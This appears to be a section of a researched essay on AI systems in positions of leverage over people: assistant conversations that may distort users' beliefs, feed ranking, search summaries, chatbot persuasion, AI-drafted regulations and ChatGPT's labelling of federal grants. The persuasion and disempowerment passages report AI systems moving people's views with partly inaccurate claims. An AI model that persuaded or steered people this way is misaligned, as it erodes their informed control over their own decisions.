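People also have formal authority over their own lives, and some ask an AI system how to use it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest but has no time asks AI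 to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates their position, they are disempowered even though they could have written their own.

Since researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have such an effect. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret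 following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. So the pressure to hand over decisions can come from users themselves, with no employer or competitor involved.

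The study has limits that matter here. Several of its researchers work at Anthropic, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations. More than 95 percent of the classifications fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale even random guesses would come that close at least half the time. Sharma and colleagues also don't count deference or lost skill as disempowerment in itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go. By the same standard, the head of purchasing could sign everything and count as fully empowered if the approved suppliers were the ones she would have wanted.

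### Taking a position back

If that proviso stops holding, it matters whether the principal can take the decision back. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can still step in afterwards, though this reduces her payoff by c. She steps in only if the correction is worth more than c to her. She therefore keeps control over large failures but gives it up over small ones, much as in Lohmann's model of central banks.

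For the head of purchasing, c has several parts. She needs the legal power to end the arrangement, which a long contract with the vendor might restrict. She also needs people who can assess suppliers, a working process for them to follow, and time to set it up while the factory keeps buying parts. Suppose the AI system's poor choices cost the company £500,000 a year. If she could restore the old process for £200,000 while the analysts still worked there, she would recover the money within five months. If restoring it cost £5 million after they had left, she would need ten years, and she might well leave the system in place.

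Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, roughly, that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs still more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take back control, and essential infrastructure becomes so entangled with AI that switching it off would be as damaging as shutting down the power grid. Each step is a sensible decision that saves time or money, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms, every round lowers E and raises c.

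Some evidence supports the part about skill. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software became worse at diagnosis without it. The rest is a forecast. The comparison with the power grid is less alarming than it sounds, because governments still change the grid's prices, fuels and safety rules even though no country can safely switch it off. A society could likewise depend completely on AI and still be able to change its goals, which Chin and colleagues count as part of control. The danger arises when people can neither switch the system off nor redirect it.

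An obvious objection to Hendrycks and colleagues is that organisations do withdraw automation that fails. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automatically compared welfare recipients' benefit records with their tax records and demanded money back. It often estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading a year's income evenly, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The government stopped relying on that method alone in November 2019, as it faced a court challenge, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million. Although Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, the government took back a decision that it had automated on a huge scale.

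The case also shows how slow and costly that can be, even with courts, a free press and officials who had checked such mismatches by hand. It hardly tests the claim that competition makes dependence permanent, because a welfare agency has no competitor to take its business if it slows down.

The software company that He and colleagues studied faced competitors and retired the AI coding assistant Cursor in February 2026, but by then its developers had largely moved to another AI tool, Claude Code. So a company may find it easy to replace a particular AI system but hard to return the work to people. The head of purchasing could guard against that by keeping two analysts to assess a random tenth of the applications from scratch. They would preserve the skill and give her a running estimate of α, but their salaries would be the first expense cut if a cheaper competitor managed without such analysts.

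## AI systems that decide what people see and which options reach them

The head of purchasing could at least see every application. Suppose instead that 200 suppliers apply and an AI system forwards ten. She can read all ten files carefully and reject any of them, but she still knows nothing about the other 190. This is agenda control, which RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes as subtler than automating people out of a decision.

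AI systems select what people see in at least three ways. They rank posts for the public, give answers that people read instead of the sources, and filter the cases and options that reach a decision-maker.

| | Ranking for the public | Answering in place of sources | Filtering for a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Posts, with records of clicks, likes and viewing time | A question, and web pages that bear on it | Applications, complaints, cases or possible plans |
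| What the system selects | The posts most likely to hold attention | Whether to answer, which pages to use, which claims to repeat | The items that look urgent, risky or promising |
| What comes out | An ordered feed | A few paragraphs with links | A shortlist, queue or dashboard |
| Who can inspect the selection | The platform; outsiders mostly by experiment | Readers can check the links, but only the company knows why an answer appeared | Whoever runs the system, if it keeps a record of what it left out |

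Each of these is an information flow in Meadows's sense. Of these, the filter for a decision-maker most resembles a leverage position, because one shortlist can determine what a whole department does. A single feed affects only one reader, but a platform orders millions of feeds with the same formula.

### A vote without control

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled how much power a person gains by choosing what others vote on. They had in mind local spending referendums, where an official such as a school superintendent (the *agenda setter*) proposes a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

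A made-up example with one voter shows how this works. The voter's ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The status quo is 20, and the setter's ideal is 90. Because the status quo is 30 below the voter's ideal, she accepts anything from 20 to 80. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the setter proposes 80 and wins. If the status quo were 45, she would accept only 45 to 55, and the setter could get at most 55.

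If the status quo q is below 50, she accepts any proposal from q to 100 − q, so the setter proposes 100 − q or 90, whichever is lower.

| Status quo | Voter accepts | Outcome | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |

In the second row, the voter casts the only vote, nobody deceives her, and she approves the proposal, yet she ends up as far from her ideal as if nothing had changed. Having the final vote therefore doesn't guarantee control over the outcome, and a poor fallback widens the gap between the two. The setter can also exercise power less visibly, by withholding a proposal. In the last row, the voter would gladly move from 70 to 50, but the setter never proposes it.

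Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them. When the fallback is zero, the voter in the example would accept anything up to 100, so the setter gets 90. If the law lets the setter spend 40 without a vote, the voter accepts at most 60. The extra authority weakens the setter, who can no longer threaten voters with having no budget.

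Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing the model on Oregon school districts. School boards there could levy a certain amount without a referendum, and the formula for that amount started from each district's 1916 tax base. Districts with a small base in 1916 therefore had a fallback near zero decades later. The model predicts that those districts would spend more than otherwise similar ones. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical analysis in 1978.

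The head of purchasing's fallback is whatever happens if she rejects the AI system's shortlist. While her analysts are still there, this is like a status quo of 45. After they leave, it is closer to 5, so she would accept much worse suppliers.

### Rivals, amendments and systems without aims

The model predicts an outcome only under strict conditions. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal 2012) lists what a modeller must specify: the setter's preferences, the voters' preferences, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. The original model covers a single vote in which the setter knows exactly what voters will accept. If a setter guesses wrong and proposes 85, the proposal fails and the budget stays at 20, so uncertainty should make proposals more moderate. An AI system with a long record of a manager's approvals might guess her limits rather well.

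Rival setters weaken the monopoly. Suppose a second setter, who wants a budget of 10, can also make a proposal. If the first proposes 80, the second can win with 21, which is 29 away from the voter's ideal of 50, while 80 is 30 away. The first can respond with 78 and the second with 23, and they keep moving towards 50. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether real competition between setters would go that far. Two AI systems from the same supplier may offer little competition if both leave out the same options.

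A voter who can amend proposals can change 80 to 50, but only if she knows that 50 is possible. Similarly, a manager who may add any supplier to the shortlist gains little from that right if the AI system is her only source of names.

Repeated proposals can give the setter more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another to voters who look ahead. The setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, if the choice has enough dimensions, as when a legislature divides money among many groups. In the one-voter example, repeated proposals don't help the setter, because once the budget is at 80 the voter refuses anything higher.

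The condition that the setter wants something is the hardest to carry over to AI. Suppose an AI system with no aim proposes a number between 0 and 100 at random. If the status quo is 20 and the voter's ideal is 50, she accepts 60 percent of proposals, and the accepted ones are on average 15 away from her ideal. When she rejects a proposal, the status quo leaves her 30 away, so her average distance across all proposals is 21. That is better than the 30 she gets from a setter who wants 90, but worse than choosing for herself.

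Most deployed systems select by some standard, such as predicted clicks or lowest price, and that standard can serve as the setter's ideal even if the system has no desires. If a vendor or an employer chose the standard, that person or company holds at least part of the position, and calling it a position held by AI would be misleading.

### Filters inside organisations

The model applies most directly to AI that filters options for a decision-maker, but measurements of such filters are hard to find. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) gives examples of AI systems that determine which patients look high-risk on a clinician's dashboard and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. It builds on the argument by political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz that power includes deciding which issues come up at all. The paper is conceptual and does not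 test how often a dashboard changes a decision.

Ranking can turn into filtering when people don't have time to review every item. An investigator with 500 cases and time for 20 will never open the case ranked 21st, even though the system has hidden nothing from her. More staff would reduce the system's influence over which cases are opened, without any change to the software.

An organisation could measure this by adding two suppliers, picked at random from the 190 the system rejected, to the head of purchasing's ten each month without telling her which they are. If she approves them as often as the others, the system is keeping out suppliers she would have wanted. If she almost always rejects them, the system roughly matches her standards, although it may still miss an unusually good supplier.

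### Feeds and political attitudes

The evidence on social media feeds is much better. Most of it comes from experiments that change some people's feeds and then survey those people, which measures influence on individuals. To show that a ranking system is in a high-leverage position, researchers would also need to know how changing the ranking affects a whole group and how easily the group can get around the system.

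During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Researchers also found no effect on polarisation in related experiments that removed political ads, reduced reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

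One explanation is that feed algorithms do not influence politics. Another is that they have an early effect that persists after they are switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

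Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. People who did so were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one.

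The accounts people followed seem to be part of the reason. At the end, 11.7 percent of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts. The group used to test switching off was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants does not explain its result. But people who had avoided the default feed may differ from other users, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

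Being able to switch a system off may not be enough to keep people in control. Any of these users could leave the algorithmic feed with a click, but their chronological feed would still contain posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested whether ranking posts differently could make people less hostile to the other political side. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, and 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which used language-model classifiers to find suitable posts. One alternative promoted posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from reliable outlets.

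Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, whereas it had grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

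The sample was 62 percent Democratic or Democratic-leaning, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Within those limits, the experiment shows that whoever ranks a feed can shift attitudes slightly in a chosen direction. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would influence one another and writers would adapt to the new ranking. This platform-wide effect matters most for the argument about high-leverage positions, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure it.

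### Answers in place of sources

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on some search pages, usually above the ordinary results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a panel of users from 2025. About 18 percent of their searches produced an overview. They clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. This comparison can't establish that the overviews caused the difference, because the questions that produce overviews may differ from those that don't.

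*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For some participants, the extension removed all of Google's AI overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, while people whose overview was hidden clicked on 0.61. The overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38 percent. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often.

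People with and without overviews made about the same number of searches, clicked on about the same number of ads, and were equally satisfied with the results. The reduction in clicks came mostly when the overview was at the top of the page, so its position seems to matter as well as its content.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to avoid it. This suggests that searchers still have alternatives and will use them if they dislike an AI system enough. In the agenda-setter model's terms, they have a good fallback, which limits Google's power over any one of them.

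Publishers are free to refuse, as the voter is, but their fallback is much worse. In a later account of the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews produced only about 8 percent of all clicks. Competition authorities in the United Kingdom have proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of the overviews. But a publisher that opts out loses those links and doesn't regain its earlier traffic, because the overview still appears, written from other sources, and draws readers away.

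That makes AI summaries the clearest case here of a position that steers a system, although the experiment measured only clicks, not how publishers responded. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites an estimate that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. It also mentions a travel blog that closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. A single case proves little, but if sites that depend on visitors close, the overviews will affect what even people who never use them can read. Google shares this position with its AI model, since the company decides where and when the overviews appear.

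Xu and colleagues also examined which searches produce overviews, running 55,393 trending searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. They were much rarer on politically sensitive topics. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive subjects but does not publish the criteria, so outsiders have to infer them from large numbers of searches.

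The sources in Google's overviews were on average more credible than the ordinary results on the first page. Nearly 30 percent of the cited sites did not appear on that page. Of 98,020 claims, about 4 percent conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7 percent had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Claims with more credible sources were not much more likely to match them, so readers can't judge an overview's accuracy by the reputation of the sites it links to. They would have to click through to the sources to check, and the overviews make people less likely to do that.

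### AI that argues

A chatbot can also select facts to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could earn cash prizes.

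The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it can produce quickly. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Earlier studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also suggest that factual detail is a major source of persuasion, but their results differ on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

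Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. People who can't tell which claims are wrong depend on whoever trains and instructs the system for its accuracy.

Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

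These findings concern influence on individuals. The participants were paid, and a typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get that much time from a voter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. To persuade people on that scale, a chatbot needs access to a large audience, and the platforms that rank feeds and deliver messages control much of that access.

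Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that supply chatbots could themselves tilt public debates by deciding which views their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Their experiments did not test this. If suppliers blocked their models from promoting a charity's cause, the charity could still hire human canvassers, but in the donation experiment canvassers had less than a third of the effect that AI had.

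## AI systems that draft, interpret and enforce rules

Rules rank one place above information flows on Meadows's list. A manager can ignore a shortlist and look for other suppliers, but a freight company that ignores a safety regulation risks being fined or losing its licence. Some governments now use AI to help write such rules, and others are building systems to do so.

An AI system that "helps" with rules can be doing very different jobs. Turning a problem into a working rule takes roughly seven stages, and some leave much more than others to the judgement of whoever does the work. The table covers American federal regulations, which are the detailed rules that agencies write to carry out statutes, and adds one planned use of AI from abroad.

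| Stage | What AI does, as of late 2026 | What US law leaves to people | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picks out existing rules to repeal | Congress limits an agency's powers, and officials choose within them | Very wide |
| Drafting | Writes proposed rules and the reasons for them | The agency must explain and defend its reasons | Wide, especially in definitions and exemptions |
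| Consulting | Sorts public comments by topic and attitude | The public may comment, and the agency must consider the comments | Moderate |
| Adopting | No role in the cases below | A responsible official, such as a cabinet secretary, issues the rule | Accept, change or drop |
| Interpreting | Labels cases as inside or outside a category | Courts can overrule an agency's reading | Wide if the wording is vague |
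| Enforcing | Supplies grounds for decisions on individual cases | People can challenge decisions in court | Small in one case, large over thousands |
| Revising | Planned in the United Arab Emirates: tracks a rule's effects and proposes amendments | Mostly the same steps as for a new rule | Wide |

Agencies have used software for years to sort public comments. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy, clip and sort the comments by hand. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

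A comment that the software labels "neutral" might point out that the rule is illegal, and an official who reads only the totals would miss it. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in the Government Executive article that officials could also tell an AI system to discard every comment that mentions race or gender.

AI has reached the drafting stage as well. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that machine learning could influence what a rule requires by finding patterns in large amounts of data.

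*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) distinguishes task-autonomy from role-autonomy. An AI system has *task-autonomy* if it can complete a particular task without direct instruction or oversight. It has *role-autonomy* if it can do a person's whole job, including choosing the tasks. A model that drafts whatever rule an official names has at most task-autonomy. If it also searches the law for gaps and drafts amendments unprompted, it has some role-autonomy and comes closer to holding a leverage position.

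### Three government projects

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would track the daily effects of laws, regularly suggest updates, and speed up law-making by up to 70 percent. In January 2026 the government released a white paper prepared with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the paper's central idea, a "digital twin" of the country's regulations that would propose amendments, simulate their effects and connect to enforcement and the courts.

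Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, said at Davos that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports a weaker version from the same panel, in which the human is in command "at this stage", though that qualification may be the newspaper's wording.

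The system was still under development in November 2026. The government hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, lawmakers and legal specialists, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). It would propose drafts for specialists to review and collect feedback on proposed laws, so the same system could write a draft and report what people thought of it. The UAE's Federal National Council debates federal laws but cannot block them, so review by specialists and ministers matters more than it would in a country with a stronger legislature.

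By January 2026, the UAE had changed 90 percent of its laws in four years, before its AI-assisted lawmaking system was finished. A government evidently doesn't need this kind of AI to rewrite its laws quickly. But AI might make constant revision practical. In *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, Pinsent Masons expects businesses to face more frequent changes if the plan succeeds.

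ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with a version of Google's language model Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic that an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

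Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to take a rule from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, reasoning that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to do the drafting. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." One employee took the plan to mean that staff would become proofreaders.

ProPublica also reported that the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. Later news coverage does not seem to have identified any published DOT rule as AI-drafted. The plan may have stalled, or the department may have published AI-drafted rules without outsiders being able to tell. A technology official in the administration had doubted from the start the department's claim to be leading the way, calling such talk "very much a marketing thing".

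The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, had a much larger target of repealing half of all federal regulations by January 2026. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked DOGE presentation that proposed using AI to help do this. Notice & Comment quotes the presentation's claim that this would save "93% of Man Hours". The program would draft the documents and attorneys would edit them. Public Citizen, an advocacy group opposed to such plans, describes a tool called SweetREX that the administration reportedly intended to release. It could choose rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with as much human oversight as the agency wanted. An agency that used all of these functions would be using one system for most of the stages in the table. But these are statements of intent, and they don't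 show how many rules AI selected or how good its drafts were.

| | UAE system | DOT plan | DOGE plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim | The Cabinet | Department leaders, under an administration committed to deregulation | DOGE |
| Who writes the text | AI proposes drafts | Gemini, with staff doing the rest | AI, with attorneys editing |
| Who can reject it | Specialists and ministers | Department leaders, the White House review office, courts | Agency officials, courts |
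| How much reviewers changed | Not yet in use | Unknown | Unknown |

People chose the aim in all three projects. At most, these cases show that AI is starting to be used to draft rules, with plans for it to suggest which rules to change.

### What a first draft settles

A model that drafts a rule can decide much of what the rule does, even when an official chooses its aim. Suppose an official asks a model to draft a rule that requires inspections of freight companies but exempts small ones, and the official doesn't define "small". The model defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 trucks. If 600 of the country's 1,000 freight companies have fewer than 20 trucks and 850 have fewer than 50, choosing 50 instead of 20 exempts another 250 companies. The official may accept the number because it looks plausible, without considering alternatives.

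Defaults can matter just as much. Most regulations stay in force until somebody repeals them. In May 2026 the US Department of Energy tried to reverse this for 21 parts of its regulations. Each part would have expired after a year unless the department acted. The department could have saved any of them, but if it had been too busy to act, it would have lost them all. National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* describes the attempt and does not mention AI. Still, any drafter, human or AI, could easily add a sentence that reverses a default, and a tired reviewer could easily miss it.

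Reviewers will also tire more if they have more to read. At 20 minutes per draft, one person using Gemini could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a proper legal review took ten hours per draft, one lawyer would need six weeks to review them all. By the time Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys. A reviewer with that backlog may have little real authority over the drafts, despite keeping formal authority.

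Agencies handed over some of this power long before AI. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies have used contractors to write rules, and that the public does not usually know whether outside interests supplied the wording (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). She thinks contractors had been weakening the assumption that agencies control the writing of their rules, and that AI "undermines it completely". That may be too strong for an agency whose experts use Gemini to tidy their prose. But officials would find it harder to guess how a language model's text is biased than to guess how a trucking association's is.

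### What can stop a draft

Zerzan's 30 days cover only the work before White House review. For most significant rules, the agency must then publish the proposal, consider public comments and issue a final version that opponents can challenge in court. Legislators must vote on a statute and, unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, can rewrite it. But they can restore an exemption only if they notice it is missing.

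Public comments stopped the Energy Department's expiry dates, at least for a while. The department had used a fast procedure for rules it expected to be uncontroversial, and had promised to withdraw this one if it received significant objections during the month-long comment period. Some people objected that the process bypassed meaningful public input, and the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect. A companion proposal with the same goal remained open. The same commenters would have had less time to read each rule if the department had issued 50 of them that month.

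Courts look closely at the preamble, the part of a regulation that explains its reasons, though the presenter at the DOT demonstration reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". At the panel Government Executive covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said a court asks whether the agency rationally connected the evidence, its reasoning and its decision. She expects agencies to struggle to show that connection if nobody can say how the AI system reached its answer.

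Dooling is less confident that courts will catch the problem. Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI made the policy decisions must first know that an agency used AI to write it. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI for particular rules, and AI text can pass undetected. Judges also apply a *presumption of regularity*, assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless someone produces evidence otherwise.

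This secrecy matters less when a rule is obviously bad. If a preamble cites a study that does not exist, opponents can attack the rule without knowing who invented the study. A rule is harder to challenge when its preamble gives respectable reasons that no official considered, and a court could uphold it. Disclosure would help, and Public Citizen quotes federal advice that agencies might prioritise transparency to make it easier for outsiders to review their AI-based decisions.

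The share of AI-drafted text that reviewers keep is unknown for the American projects. The 80 to 90 percent figure from the DOT demonstration was a presenter's estimate of how much of the work Gemini could do, not a measure of how much of its text reviewers kept.

An agency could list each definition, threshold, exemption and deadline in a rule and record whether an official specified it in advance, changed it later or accepted what the model supplied. This would be more useful than measuring how much of the first AI draft's wording survives in the published rule. Reviewers of the freight rule could keep 99 percent of the words but change 50 trucks to 20, or they could rewrite every sentence and leave the number at 50.

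### When enforcement becomes the rule

When an AI system applies the same test to every grant or licence application, that test can become the rule in practice, even if it differs from the official text. The system's decisions can then have much the same effect as writing the rules, though each one seems minor by comparison.

Soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two DOGE staff members arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds museums, research and films. Trump had ordered an end to funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, the two men put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each one related "at all to DEI".

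ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an inclusive experience. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a study of how the plastics industry had influenced local policy, giving only "#DEI" as its explanation. DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. Ascher does not say how many of those grants ChatGPT had assessed individually.

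In many cases, ChatGPT labelled a grant as DEI only because it mentioned a particular race or gender. That became the working definition of DEI, and an applicant could have learned more about what the agency would fund from ChatGPT's answers than from the president's order. If 50 officials had read 28 files each, they would have disagreed about what counted as DEI, and some would probably have kept the whaling museum's grant. Using one prompt and one model meant that a mistaken idea of what counts as DEI could affect every similar grant at once.

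Australia's Robodebt scheme changed a rule in much the same way, without using a language model. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly earnings, but the scheme often assessed people on average earnings instead.

In May 2026 a federal court ruled the NEH cancellations unconstitutional. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising disfavoured ideas, and equal protection by cancelling grants because they referred to a race or gender. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided "context". The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were "the Government's own".

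*The Digital Gorilla* argues that agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, while the legal standards for delegation and court review still focus on human officials. In this case, that focus helped the people who had lost their grants, because the court could attribute the AI system's output to the officials who had used it. The written exchange also made the officials' motive easy to prove. Ascher, a critic of AI-driven deregulation, calls such direct evidence extremely rare in constitutional cases.

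The ruling also makes it hard to say that AI held the high-leverage position. DOGE chose the aim and the question, while ChatGPT decided which grants fitted. DOGE could have overruled any of the labels, and one person spending ten minutes on each grant could have checked all 1,400 in about six weeks. DOGE's staff gave up control over the details by not checking the labels. But the ruling came the year after the cancellations, too late for a museum that had already dismissed its staff to simply resume the project.

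Other governments plan to automate far more decisions. In April 2026 the UAE's Cabinet announced it would move 50 percent of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes trade licence applications and issues the licences. According to Al Bayan, she said applicants must receive fair treatment, know who is responsible and be able to challenge a mistaken or biased decision.

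A right to challenge decisions protects the people who use it, but others may stay bound by the same mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants because their addresses are in an unusual format, and one in 20 appeals. Even if all 50 appeals succeed, 950 people still have no licence. To help them, the ministry would have to notice the pattern in the appeals, correct the agent's instructions and reopen the cases of people who did not appeal.

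## AI agents that organise themselves and reshape institutions

When a ministry corrects its licensing agent's instructions, it changes a rule. If the agent could create other agents, add steps to the process and decide which office handles appeals, it would have some power over the ministry's structure. Meadows called this kind of power self-organisation and ranked it one place above rules.

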